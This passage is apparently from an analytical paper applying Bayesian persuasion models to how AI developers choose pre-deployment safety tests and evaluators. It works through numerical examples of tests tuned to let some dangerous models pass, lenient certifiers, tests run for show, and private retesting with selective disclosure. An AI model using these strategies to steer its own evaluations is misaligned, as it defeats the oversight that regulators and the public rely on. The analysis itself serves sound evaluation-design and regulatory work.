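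Suppose the best available test is 90% accurate and the prior probability of danger is still 0.4. A pass lowers that probability to 0.07, further than deployment requires. If the developer also clears about one in eighteen flagged models at random, the probability of danger after a pass rises to exactly 0.1, the highest that permits deployment, and the chance of deployment rises from 0.58 to 0.604. No company would clear flagged models at random, but a slightly looser pass mark would have a similar effect.

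### Tough and lenient tests

Developers often choose between examiners who are equally competent but differ in how easily they pass a model. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) studies this choice for a firm launching a product. It measures an examiner's expertise by how much more likely a good product is to pass than a bad one, and holds that difference fixed while toughness varies.

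When the pass rates for good and bad products differ by 50 percentage points, the softest test passes every good product and half the bad ones, while the toughest passes half the good ones and none of the bad ones. If "good" means a safe AI model, the softest test is the one-sided test from the basic result. The toughest test is one-sided in the opposite direction, so a pass proves that the model is safe.

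In the model, the firm knows whether its product is good, but customers do not. A firm with a bad product copies what a firm with a good product would do, because any other choice would reveal that its product is bad. Customers therefore learn only from the test result, not from the choice of test. The firm sets its price after the result is public.

Gill and Sgroi prove that the firm always has its product tested and always picks either the toughest or the softest test available. A numerical example helps show why. Suppose customers have almost no information of their own, and the product is worth 1 to them if it is good and nothing if it is bad. They will then pay a price equal to the probability that it is good. The table gives the average price that a firm with a good product can expect, using the 50-point difference from above.

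| Customers' initial belief that the product is good | No test | Softest test | Halfway | Toughest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.462 | 0.453 | 0.588 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.824 | 0.766 | 0.769 |

A good product always passes the softest test, but the pass proves little. It passes the toughest test half the time and then sells at the full price of 1. If it fails, the firm cuts the price and still earns something. The halfway test is the worst of the three in both rows because a pass becomes more persuasive at an increasing rate as the test gets tougher. A firm that gives up a certain pass therefore does best with the toughest test.

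When customers have little information of their own, the toughest test is best for the seller if they initially think the product is probably bad, and the softest is best if they think it is probably good. When customers have very good information, the softest test is best whatever they believed at first, because buyers of a good product already tend to think well of it. Gill and Sgroi illustrate this with two Microsoft launches, which are weak evidence because they were picked to fit the theory. Microsoft gave an early preview of the familiar Windows 7 to a friendly blogger, but offered the PC version of the game Halo to a site that had called the original overrated.

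### Toughness with a fixed threshold

A developer seeking permission to deploy has no price to adjust, and this changes the answer. Take the same 50-point difference, a prior of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1, with the usual 360 safe and 240 dangerous models:

| Test | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
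| Softest | 360 | 120 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Flags 40% of safe models | 216 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Toughest | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

As in the basic result, the developer wants the softest test that still convinces, and here that test lies between the extremes. If the difference in pass rates were 5/6 or more, even the softest test on offer would be convincing enough. At exactly 5/6, it would be the developer's ideal test, which misses one dangerous model in six.

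In *Sequential decisions with tests* (2008), Gill and Sgroi had reached a similar conclusion for fixed prices. In that model, people decide one after another whether to endorse a product, and each can see what the others did. A very mildly tough test is best, because passing it is just enough to persuade people whose private information was unfavourable, and their endorsements lead everyone after them to endorse the product too. Gill and Sgroi attribute the difference between their results to pricing.

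When the prior probability of danger is below the threshold for blocking deployment, a developer that must submit to some test can be less likely to be blocked under the toughest test than the softest. Suppose the prior is 0.05. The softest test flags half the dangerous models and no safe ones, so every flag blocks deployment, and the developer is blocked 2.5% of the time. The toughest test flags all the dangerous models and half the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 50 dangerous and 475 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 9.5% chance of being dangerous. That is still below the threshold, so the decision-maker deploys it anyway.

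*The Superiority of Tough Reviewers in a Model of Simultaneous Sales*, an earlier preprint by Gill and Sgroi, makes much the same point about reviews. Customers expect a pessimistic reviewer to withhold an endorsement, so they think only slightly worse of a product that doesn't get one. An outsider who sees a developer invite a famously tough evaluator therefore can't tell whether the developer needs a convincing pass or expects people to discount a fail.

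### Friendlier certifiers for more attractive proposals

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models how the sponsor of a new technology chooses who will certify it. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the sponsor's interests compared with the users'. A tougher certifier endorses less often, but its endorsement persuades users more. The main finding is that sponsors with more attractive technologies choose friendlier certifiers.

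Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) set out a compact version of the model in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. A user's benefit from adopting the technology is a + b + c. Everyone knows a, the proposal's visible appeal, but nobody knows b, its hidden quality, until the certifier investigates. The sponsor chooses c, the concessions it makes to users, such as cheap or free licences. The certifier endorses if the users' benefit plus α times the sponsor's profit is at least zero, so a higher α means a certifier friendlier to the sponsor. Users then adopt if their expected benefit, given the endorsement, is at least zero.

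Suppose b is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the sponsor earns 1 if users adopt and makes no concessions. Users would reject a proposal with a = −0.25 without an endorsement. A certifier with α = 0.75 endorses it whenever b is at least −0.5, which happens 75% of the time. The average b among endorsed proposals is then 0.25, which exactly offsets the −0.25, so users are just willing to adopt. A certifier that cared only about users would endorse 37.5% of the time, and a friendlier one, with α above 0.75, would endorse so often that users would ignore it.

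For a weaker proposal with a = −0.5, the friendliest certifier that users will still believe has α = 0.5 and endorses half the time. At a = 0, a certifier that always endorses is enough.

This is the basic result, with the certifier's sympathies in place of error rates. The chosen certifier endorses every proposal users would want and as many others as they will tolerate, which leaves users indifferent between adopting and rejecting an endorsed proposal. Likewise, a developer whose model already looks fairly safe would pick a friendly evaluator, and one with a worrying model would pick a strict one. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) adds that a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. In the example, α can be at most 0.75 for the better proposal and 0.5 for the weaker one.

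Sponsors can also win users over by making concessions, and sponsors of weaker proposals make more of them. An AI developer might likewise offer tighter safeguards or narrower permitted uses. The exception is when the concession is simply a lower royalty and the best royalty is still above zero. The sponsor then picks a certifier that weighs the sponsor's and users' interests equally, however attractive the proposal, because it can collect the users' gains through the price.

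The link between larger concessions and stricter certifiers also depends on having many certifiers to choose from. Chiao and colleagues show that when there are only a few, a friendly certifier may have to demand large concessions too, because its endorsement alone would not make a weak proposal acceptable.

### When the developer does not know the threshold

So far the decision-maker's threshold has been common knowledge. Suppose instead that the developer knows only that it lies between 0.05 and 0.15, with every value equally likely. The developer's payoff is now the probability that the decision-maker approves. It is 1 up to a posterior of 0.05, falls linearly to 0 at 0.15, and stays there.

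At a prior of 0.4, the developer's best test is the one it would choose if it knew the threshold was 0.05, because a pass then satisfies even the strictest decision-maker in the range. A test designed to give a posterior of 0.06 after a pass would pass slightly more models, but one pass in ten would not lead to approval.

The decision-maker benefits when the developer is unsure of the threshold. If the true threshold is 0.1, the decision-maker gains about 0.32 per model. It would gain as much by announcing a threshold of 0.05, but then it would have to keep to that threshold. The benefit depends on the developer believing that the decision-maker might be strict.

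A smooth curve needs a little more work. Let the probability of deployment at posterior x be

v(x) = 1 − 3x² + 2x³

The developer faces this curve if the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1 but is most likely near 1/2. A decision-maker this lenient is unrealistic for severe dangers, but the algebra is simple. The curve falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1, getting steeper until x = 1/2 and flatter after that.

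To find the concave closure, we draw a line from (1, 0) that is tangent to the concave part of the curve at a point s. The curve's slope at s is −6s(1 − s). Its height there is (1 − s)²(1 + 2s), so the slope of the line is −(1 − s)(1 + 2s). Setting the two slopes equal gives 6s = 1 + 2s, so s = 1/4.

For priors up to 1/4, the concave curve equals v, and the developer wants no test. Above 1/4, the curve is the straight line (9/8)(1 − x), and the developer wants a one-sided test that leaves the probability of danger at 1/4 after a pass and at 1 after a flag.

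*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) gives a way to check an answer like this. A test is optimal if some straight line lies on or above the payoff curve everywhere and touches it at each posterior the test can produce. Here the gap between the line and the curve is 2(1 − x)(x − 1/4)², which is never negative and is zero only at 1/4 and 1, as required.

At a prior of 0.4, the developer's best test misses half the dangerous models and passes a model 80% of the time. The decision-maker approves a passing model with probability 27/32, so the developer's overall chance of approval is 0.675. It would be 0.648 with no test and 0.6 with a perfect test. If the threshold were known to be 0.1, the developer would prefer a perfect test to no test at this prior. When the threshold is uncertain, it prefers no test to a perfect one, and this holds at every prior below 1/2.

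A developer below a known threshold can run some tests for show without risking approval. Uncertainty about the threshold also removes that option, because every flag then lowers its chance of approval. The loss can be very small, though. At a prior of 0.05, the earlier test that flagged 40% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones lowers the chance of deployment from 0.993 to 0.991, and a developer might well accept that to keep up appearances.

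The one-sided test does not depend on this particular formula. If we measure the probability of safety instead of danger, the curve steepens and then flattens, which economists call S-shaped. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) reports that, for such curves in general, the best policy fully reveals the states below some cut-off and lumps together all those above it. *On Monotone Persuasion* (2024) covers the case of only a few distinct states, where the state at the cut-off may be partly revealed and partly lumped in with the better ones. With just two states, safe and dangerous, the best policy is to pass every safe model and some of the dangerous ones.

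Other beliefs about the threshold change the shape of v. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, v is the straight line 1 − x, and the developer doesn't care which test it runs. If strict thresholds are likelier than lenient ones all the way down to zero, v can be convex everywhere. For example, if v(x) = (1 − x)², the developer wants a perfect test at every prior. Even at a prior of 0.05, a perfect test raises its chance of deployment from 0.90 to 0.95. The prediction that a developer with a safe-looking model avoids informative tests therefore fails if there is a good chance that the decision-maker tolerates almost no risk.

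### When the answer can be a restricted release

Decision-makers can also allow a restricted release, as with the preview of GPT-5.6. Suppose the decision-maker allows full release up to a posterior of t1, restricted release between t1 and t2, and no release above t2. Full release is worth 1 to the developer, and restricted release is worth k, which is between 0 and 1.

The payoff curve now has two steps, with outer corners at (t1, 1) and (t2, k). The second corner matters only if it lies above the straight line from (t1, 1) to (1, 0), which gave the one-sided test in the basic result. At t2, the height of that line is (1 − t2)/(1 − t1). This is the developer's chance of full release if it starts from a prior of t2 and runs the one-sided test, which leads to either full release or none. If k is lower than this, the developer does better with the test than with a restricted release, and the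 basic result stands. If k is higher, the concave curve has to pass through the second corner.

Take t1 = 0.1 and t2 = 0.5, so that the critical value is 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, and let k be 0.7. At a prior of 0.3, the best test leads to posteriors of 0.1 and 0.5, each half the time. Among 600 models, 180 are dangerous and 420 are safe, and the test sorts them like this:

| Result | Safe models | Dangerous models | Probability of danger | Decision |
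|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 270 | 30 | 0.1 | Full release |
| Flag | 150 | 150 | 0.5 | Restricted release |

The developer's best test gives it an expected payoff of 0.85, compared with 0.778 from the one-sided test and 0.7 from either a perfect test or no test. The best test misses one dangerous model in six and flags 36% of the safe ones, so neither result is conclusive. False alarms only hurt the developer in the basic model, but here they help it by keeping the share of safe models in the flagged group high enough for a restricted release.

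The same thing happens at any prior between t1 and t2 when k exceeds the critical value. If k were 0.5 in this example, the two-way test would be worth only 0.75, and the developer would again prefer the one-sided test.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* contains a similar case, in which a firm decides how much to invest after reading a central bank's report on the economy. The report that serves the policymaker best is right three times in four, whether the economy is good or bad. This is an equal-accuracy test with q = 0.75, although the policymaker could have chosen any error rates.

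A developer doesn't need a test with a third result just because the regulator has a third possible decision. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* shows that the sender, here the developer, always has an optimal test whose posterior beliefs are affinely independent, so with only two states there are at most two of them. A regulator that wants a detailed score before choosing between full and restricted release will therefore have to ask for it.

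Restricted release has its largest effect on models whose prior probability of being dangerous is above t2. At a prior of 0.7, with only full release on offer, the developer would need a test that missed no more than 5% of dangerous models, and its chance of deployment would be 0.333. If a restricted release worth 0.7 is also available, the developer does better with a test that yields a posterior of 0.5. That test misses 43% of dangerous models and gives the developer an expected payoff of 0.42. Adding restricted release therefore makes a very weak test good enough for the developer, unless the decision-maker makes restricted release less valuable or lowers t2.

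## When the developer bears the harm or holds different beliefs

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer earns the same from deployment whether its model is safe or dangerous, shares the decision-maker's beliefs, and tests for free. Real developers can face lawsuits and lose customers after a disaster, and their employees may not want to cause one. They usually know their models better than outsiders do, and they pay for their tests.

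### A developer that loses from deploying a dangerous model

Suppose the developer still gains 1 from any deployment but loses L if the model it deploys is dangerous. L can stand for damages, lost reputation or the developer's own concern about the harm, measured in units of the gain from deployment. The developer's average payoff at posterior x is then 1 − Lx up to the deployment threshold t, and 0 beyond it.

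To find the best test, we compare this curve with the straight line 1 − x, which joins its two ends. If L is greater than 1, the curve lies below the line everywhere except at the ends, so the line is the lowest concave curve on or above it. Because the ends represent certainty, the developer then wants a perfect test at every prior, whatever the threshold.

If L is less than 1, the corner of the payoff curve at t sticks out above the line. The concave curve follows v up to t and then runs straight down to 0 at x = 1. At a prior p above t, its height is

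(1 − Lt)(1 − p)/(1 − t)

The straight part still joins posteriors of t and 1, as in the basic result. So the developer wants no test when the prior is below the threshold, and the same one-sided test with the same miss rate when it is above. When L = 1, a developer with a prior below the threshold is indifferent between no test and a perfect test.

Counting models gives the same answer. If a test passes every safe model and a share m of the dangerous ones, and the decision-maker deploys whatever passes, the developer earns

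(1 − p) + pm(1 − L)

Each dangerous model that gets through adds 1 − L to the developer's payoff, a gain when L is below 1 and a loss when L is above 1. The table shows the developer's expected payoff with a threshold of 0.1.

| Prior | L | No test | Test that misses one in six | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.942 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.633 | 0.60 |
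| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.60 |

A developer that could have a perfect test for free would therefore choose a weaker one only if it stood to gain from deploying a model it knew to be dangerous. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the general condition. A perfect test is best for the sender, here the developer, if and only if the sender does at least as well by revealing everything as by stopping at any belief a test could produce. In this case, 1 − x must be at least 1 − Lx, so L must be at least 1. The condition also applies when the two sides have different priors, and the cut-off for L is still 1.

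The developer and the decision-maker can agree completely about which test to run even if the developer cares less about the harm. At a threshold of 0.1, a developer that cared as much as the decision-maker would have L = 10, since 1 − 10x is zero at x = 0.1. A developer with L = 2 still agrees with the decision-maker about the test, although it would deploy a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous and the decision-maker would refuse.

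However, the developer's preference depends on the loss it expects to bear itself. Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to the developer and a dangerous model could do $50 billion of damage. If there is a 3% chance that the damage happens and the developer has to pay for it, the expected loss is $1.5 billion and L is 0.75. The developer still wants the weaker test, even though the possible damage is 25 times its gain. At a 6% chance, L is 1.5 and the developer wants a perfect test.

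The terms of liability matter as well as the amount. If a court held developers responsible only for dangers their own tests had revealed, a developer that never tested would not be liable for deploying a dangerous model. With a prior below the threshold, it would again prefer not to test.

False alarms can also lead a developer that bears the harm to reject a test. Suppose the best available test is 90% accurate and, like those in the previous section, makes both kinds of error equally often. At a prior of 0.05, a developer with L = 2 earns 0.85 with this test and 0.9 without it, because the test would block a tenth of the safe models. The developer gains from the test only if L is above about 3.1. At L = 10, it has the same preferences as the decision-maker, so by Blackwell's theorem it never loses from a more informative test. When L is between 1 and 10, the developer wants a perfect test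 but may turn down an imperfect one, so a refusal doesn't show that it is indifferent to the harm.

### When the developer is more confident than the decision-maker

A developer may honestly think its model is much safer than the decision-maker does. Suppose the developer puts the probability of danger at 0.05 and the decision-maker puts it at 0.4. Each knows the other's view but doesn't change its own because of it. For simplicity, let L be 0 again.

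Alonso and Câmara show that concavification still works if one side's beliefs can be translated into the other's. Both sides see the same result and agree on the test's error rates, so each multiplies its own odds of danger by the same number. The decision-maker's odds start out about 12.7 times as high as the developer's, and this ratio stays the same after any test result. When the decision-maker's posterior is 0.1, the developer's is therefore 1/115, or just under 0.9%. The developer can treat its problem as the basic one with a prior of 0.05 and a threshold of 1/115.

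The developer's preferred test still misses one dangerous model in six, because the decision-maker is the one the developer has to convince. But the developer expects to pass this test 95.8% of the time and a perfect test 95% of the time, a difference of less than one percentage point.

The next table keeps the decision-maker's prior at 0.4 and varies the developer's own estimate. The preferred test is the same in every row.

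| Developer's own estimate of danger | Expects to pass its preferred test | Expects to pass a perfect test | Expected cost of the perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.8% | 95% | 0.8 points |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 60% | 6.7 points |
| 0.8 | 33.3% | 20% | 13.3 points |

Strictly speaking, the confident developer still wants the weaker test, but almost any other consideration could change that, such as the risk of misjudging the decision-maker. If the decision-maker's prior were 0.45 instead of 0.4, a pass on the one-in-six test would leave the probability of danger at 0.12, and the decision-maker would refuse. A developer that is nearly sure of passing can guard against this by choosing a sharper test. A developer that expects its model to be dangerous has the most to lose from a sharp test.

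Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove a general result about this kind of confidence. Roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects a more informative test to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. In our example, the developer expects the decision-maker's estimate of danger to stay at 0.4 without a test, but to fall on average to about 0.14 with the one-in-six test and to 0.05 with a perfect test. The decision-maker expects a perfect test to raise the developer's estimate to 0.4 on average. Both may welcome the same test because each expects the result to support their own view.

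Disagreement can also make a developer more eager to avoid tests. Alonso and Câmara call a receiver a "believer" if it already thinks at least as well of the sender's case as the sender does. Suppose the decision-maker is a believer who puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.05 and would approve it without a test, while the developer puts that probability at 0.4. The developer expects a perfect test to block its model 40% of the time, so its expected loss from the test is eight times that of a developer that shared the decision-maker's view.

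A test may still help the sender when the receiver is already more optimistic than she is, if there are more than two possible states and the receiver responds by degrees. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new policy, and his effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, while the bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The bureaucrat's effort starts at 1.7, and the politician expects a fully revealing trial to reduce it to 1.1. But she can run a trial that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it isn't, in which case the bureaucrat raises his effort to 1.83. Otherwise he lowers it to 1.5, so she expects an average effort of 1.8.

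She gains because the two disagree about how likely the good result is. Alonso and Câmara prove that such a trial exists for almost every pair of differing priors when there are at least three states and the response is smooth. An AI developer could do something similar if danger came in several degrees and the decision-maker widened or narrowed the release accordingly. If models are only safe or dangerous and the threshold is fixed, a developer already sure of approval has nothing to gain.

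These results assume that both sides agree on how good the test is, and for AI evaluations they may not. If the developer says its test misses one dangerous model in six but the decision-maker thinks it misses one in three, then after a pass the decision-maker still puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.18, which is too high for approval.

### When the choice of test reveals what the developer knows

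A decision-maker can reasonably keep its own prior if the developer has no better information. But the developer probably does, so a careful decision-maker will consider what the developer's choice of test implies about the model. Alonso and Câmara note that if the receiver doesn't do this, an informed sender can choose its test as though the two openly disagreed.

In *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, Perez-Richet (2014) studies the extreme case in which the sender knows the truth before choosing a test. The receiver sees which test the sender chose, then makes a yes-or-no decision. In our terms, developers with dangerous models always choose the same test as developers with safe ones, since any other choice would reveal the danger, so the decision-maker learns nothing from the choice of test.

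The decision-maker's suspicion still limits which tests developers can choose. If a perfect test is available, a developer with a safe model can always win approval by running it, so it never chooses a test that might flag its model. Every safe model therefore passes in every equilibrium. With a threshold of 0.1, the share of dangerous models that pass can range from none to one in six if the prior is 0.4, and from none to all of them if the prior is 0.05.

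Which of these outcomes occurs depends on what the decision-maker infers from an unexpected choice. Suppose the prior is 0.05 and the decision-maker assumes that any developer that declines a perfect test has a dangerous model. Developers with safe models will then take the test, and those with dangerous models can't avoid rejection by declining it. If the decision-maker instead infers nothing from declining, no developer tests and the decision-maker approves every model. Both patterns are stable, so a developer with a safe-looking model may run a strong test because everyone expects it to.

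Perez-Richet tries several ways of ruling out unreasonable beliefs. The three main ones all pick the outcomes that are best for the safe type, but when a perfect test is available, they still allow the whole range. If we also require that no developer could do better without another doing worse, only the basic result remains. If developers care even slightly about being thought safe after securing approval, only the perfect test remains. *Informed Information Design* lends some support to the basic result. It finds that, in settings that include yes-or-no decisions, a test that was best for the sender before the sender learned the truth remains a defensible choice afterwards.

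When no perfect test exists, small changes in the available tests can have large effects. Perez-Richet considers noisy tests that differ only in precision and a receiver who would approve without a test. A developer with a safe model then wants either the least or the most precise test. The same happens with the equally accurate tests at a prior of 0.05, where raising the legal minimum accuracy past 68% makes the developer switch from a harmless test to the most accurate one available.

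Most developers know something, but not everything, about their models. *Bayesian signaling* (Hedlund 2014) gives the sender an imperfect private clue and assumes that its payoff changes smoothly with the receiver's belief, as a developer's does when it is unsure of the threshold. Senders with good and bad clues then no longer choose the same test, unless both choose a fully revealing one. The published version, *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender* (Hedlund 2017), reaches the same conclusion using a different rule for what the receiver may reasonably believe.

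A developer with good internal results can distinguish itself from one with bad results by choosing a precise test, because it expects to do better on that test. Suppose a decision-maker who believes a model is dangerous with probability x approves it with probability 1 − x². A developer with good internal results puts the probability of danger at 0.1, and one with bad results puts it at 0.4. If the decision-maker could see those results, neither developer would test, because the approval probability is concave in x. They would be approved with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.84, respectively.

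Outsiders can't see a developer's results, so if a developer with good results stayed silent, one with bad results would stay silent too and be mistaken for it. The developer with good results therefore has to run a test that the other doesn't want to copy. Of these tests, the one that least reduces its chance of approval flags no safe models and misses about 61% of the dangerous ones. A developer with bad results would win approval about 84% of the time whether it ran this test or stayed silent, so it has no reason to copy. The developer with good results wins approval about 96% of the time, which is less than if outsiders could see its results but far more than if they thought its results were bad.

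Declining the test now counts as bad news, but a flag is worse because it proves that the model is dangerous, while declining leaves the probability of danger at 0.4. Hedlund finds that this holds in general. The result conflicts with the basic prediction that developers with safe-looking models avoid informative tests, although the test in this example catches only two in five dangerous models.

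If the threshold is known and the decision is yes or no, partly informed developers may all choose the same test. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, finds that when tests are free, there are many equilibria in which every sender runs the same one-sided test, provided that a good clue alone wouldn't win approval. When a test already passes every safe model, a developer can gain from switching only if the new test passes more of the dangerous ones. A weaker test appeals most to developers with bad clues, so the decision-maker is right to be suspicious of a switch to one.

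### When testing is costly

*Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) adds a cost of information to the example of the prosecutor and the judge. The prosecutor's cost is a number k times the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. When k is 0, the prosecutor chooses the same investigation as in the basic result, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants. When k is 2, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates only 72% of guilty defendants and 31% of innocent ones, and the judge convicts 43% of defendants. When k is 10, the prosecutor doesn't investigate at all.

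The investigation at k = 2 makes both kinds of error because proving innocence conclusively has become too costly. A developer facing similar costs would also replace the one-sided test with one that sometimes flags safe models, so a flag would no longer prove that a model is dangerous.

A fixed price per attempt works differently. On the task that a dangerous model solves one time in ten, the developer needs about seventeen attempts at a prior of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1. Those attempts give it a two-thirds chance of deployment, so the developer will pay for them if each costs less than about 3.9% of the value of deployment. At a threshold of 0.01, it needs about forty attempts, and the most it will pay for each falls to 1.5%. If an attempt costs 2% of the value of deployment, tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the developer give up on testing. The decision-maker then gets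 no information, whereas the more lenient threshold would have produced some. This limits the case for announcing a very strict threshold.

Below the threshold, a developer that bears the harm also tests less when each attempt costs money. With L = 2 and a prior of 0.05, the first attempt is worth 0.5% of the value of deployment, and each further attempt is worth 10% less than the one before. If each attempt costs 0.1% of the value of deployment, the developer stops after sixteen and accepts a miss rate of about 19%. If each costs more than 0.5%, the developer doesn't test.

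Gentzkow and Kamenica show that when the sender has a single best test at each cost, raising k never leads the sender to choose a more informative one. However, it may be impossible to rank the tests chosen before and after the increase by informativeness, and they construct a case in which the receiver gains from higher costs. In the courtroom example, the judge's payoff doesn't change, because even the free investigation didn't raise it.

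Costs also affect what a developer's choice of test reveals. In Jiang's model, evidence in the sender's favour may cost more or less to produce than evidence against. When favourable evidence isn't much more expensive, senders with more favourable private information choose more informative tests than they would if that information were public. When it is much more expensive, a strong test costs the most for senders who expect good results. All senders may then choose the same test, which can be less informative than the one an uninformed sender would run.

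Capability tests could fall into this second group. If an evaluator stops at the first success, testing a safe model takes all seventeen attempts, while testing a dangerous one takes about eight on average. Jiang's model leaves open the details that determine whether a difference of that size is enough to change the outcome for AI.

### Unannounced extra tests

A developer that can test in private and publish only the results it likes needs a test that looks more accurate to get the same payoff as in the basic result. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* gives an example in which the developer can always run one test and has an even chance, after each, of being able to run another. With a prior of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1, each test must miss only one dangerous model in eleven for a published pass to be as convincing as a pass on a single test that misses one in six. The result fails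 if the developer might have been unable to test at all, because some safe models would then come with no evidence and the decision-maker would refuse them. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who runs one test publicly and may then run others in secret. The sender can still get its full payoff when the decision is yes-or-no, but may not when there is a middle option such as restricted release, because the decision-maker wonders why a developer that settles for the middle option hasn't produced a better result.

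## How a motive to advertise capability reverses the prediction

In the cases so far, the developer never gains when outsiders come to believe that its model is dangerous. But the skills that make a model dangerous can also make it valuable. An attacker could misuse a model that can find flaws in software, but a bank would pay to check its own systems with it. Investors may also take a test result that shows this skill as a sign that the company is ahead of its rivals. A developer has an advertising motive if it gains when customers, investors or governments believe its model is highly capable.

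In the simplest version, the dangerous capability is also the one that buyers want. A "capable" model has it, a "weak" model lacks it, and x is still the posterior probability that the model is capable. "Buyers" means everyone who rewards a high x, including investors.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their method still works with several receivers if they all see the same result. At each posterior, the developer adds its payoff from the decision-maker to its payoff from buyers. It then finds the best test by concavifying this total, as before.

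Adding a second audience does not by itself reverse the prediction. In *Persuading Multiple Audiences*, Inostroza (2020) studied a policymaker who examines a bank while several types of market participant watch. The best examination is opaque when the bank's assets are good and transparent when they are poor, much as in the basic result. A reversal requires the two audiences to reward opposite beliefs, but this condition does not guarantee a reversal.

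### Proportional rewards cancel out

Suppose buyers give the developer a reward λx, proportional to their belief x. Bayes plausibility keeps the average posterior at the prior p, so the developer expects λp from buyers whichever test it runs.

With a prior of 0.4, a deployment threshold of 0.1 and λ = 3, buyers pay 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 if there is no test. If the developer uses the test that misses one dangerous model in six, the model passes with probability two-thirds and buyers then pay 0.3. Otherwise it is flagged and they pay 3. The average payment is again 1.2. Because the average payment is the same under every test, the developer still prefers the one-in-six test, and would do so even if λ were 300.

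The argument also works when capability lies on a scale. If investors pay in proportion to the score they expect from a model, no test changes the average payment. If rewards are not proportional, the developer needs to know how far a test can spread those expected scores. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) describes which spreads are possible.

A proportional reward affects which test the developer wants if the developer is more confident in its model's ability than buyers are. For example, if the developer puts the probability that the model is capable at 0.6 and buyers put it at 0.2, the developer expects a perfect test to triple the average reward. When everyone shares a prior, only the curvature of the reward can change which test the developer wants.

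### A prize for convincing buyers

Suppose buyers award a fixed prize λ, such as a government contract or a round of investment, only once their belief reaches some level c. If c is higher than the deployment threshold t, any result that wins the prize also leads the decision-maker to refuse deployment.

The prize therefore has to come from people who will pay even if the developer can't deploy this model, such as investors betting on the company's next one. If buyers pay only for a model they can use, the developer never receives the prize, and the basic result still holds.

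The developer's payoff is now 1 up to a posterior of t, 0 between t and c, and λ from c upwards. If λ is below 1, the concave curve is flat up to t and then falls in a straight line to λ at a posterior of 1. This line still joins posteriors of t and 1, so the developer wants the same tests as in the basic result, and the prize only raises its payoff after a flag.

If λ is above 1, the concave curve starts at 1 when x is 0, rises in a straight line to λ at x = c, and stays flat after that. The corner at t now lies below the line. At any prior below c, the best test leads to a posterior of either 0 or c and gives the developer

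1 + (λ − 1)p/c

At priors of c or more, buyers are already convinced, and the developer wants no test.

With a threshold of 0.1, c = 0.5, λ = 3 and a prior of 0.05, the decision-maker deploys an untested model and the developer earns 1. A perfect test finds the model weak 95% of the time and capable 5% of the time, so the developer earns an average of 0.95 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10. Out of 1,000 models, the developer's best test flags all 50 capable ones and 50 of the 950 weak ones. Buyers then put the chance that a flagged model is capable at 0.5, which meets c and wins the prize. The other 900 models are all weak, so the decision-maker deploys them, and the developer earns an average of 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.20.

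In the basic result, the developer's test passes every safe model and misses some dangerous ones. A developer who wants to advertise capability instead chooses a test that flags every capable model and some weak ones. The test's false alarm rate is the prior odds of capability, p/(1 − p), divided by the odds at c, c/(1 − c). Here that is 1/19, or about 5%.

The next table uses the same values of t, c and λ.

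| Prior | False alarm rate of the best test | Payoff with no test | With a perfect test | With the best test | Chance of deployment with the best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 0 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | no test | 3 | 2.20 | 3 | 0 |

Without a prize for appearing capable, the developer avoids testing a model that looks safe and wants a sharper test the more dangerous the model looks. With the prize, the developer wants the sharpest test for the model that looks weakest, and a noisier test as outsiders' prior belief that the model is capable rises. The developer stops testing once outsiders think the model is probably capable.

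The decision-maker gains from the developer's motive to advertise. Every model it deploys after the advertising developer's test is safe, so its gain per model equals the chance of deployment in the last column. At a prior of 0.05, the gain is 0.90, compared with 0.5 when the developer runs no test. At a prior of 0.4, the gain is 0.2, compared with zero under the usual one-sided test. But at 0.4 the advertising developer's test flags two-thirds of the safe models, so the public never gets to use them.

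To build such a test, the developer would elicit capabilities thoroughly to avoid missing a capable model, and would set the threshold for flagging low enough that some weak models are flagged too. If weak models never succeed at the tasks, as in the earlier example with seventeen attempts, more attempts produce no false alarms, so the developer would have to add easier tasks or count partial successes. An outsider who sees only the thorough elicitation can't tell this developer from one that needs a convincing pass.

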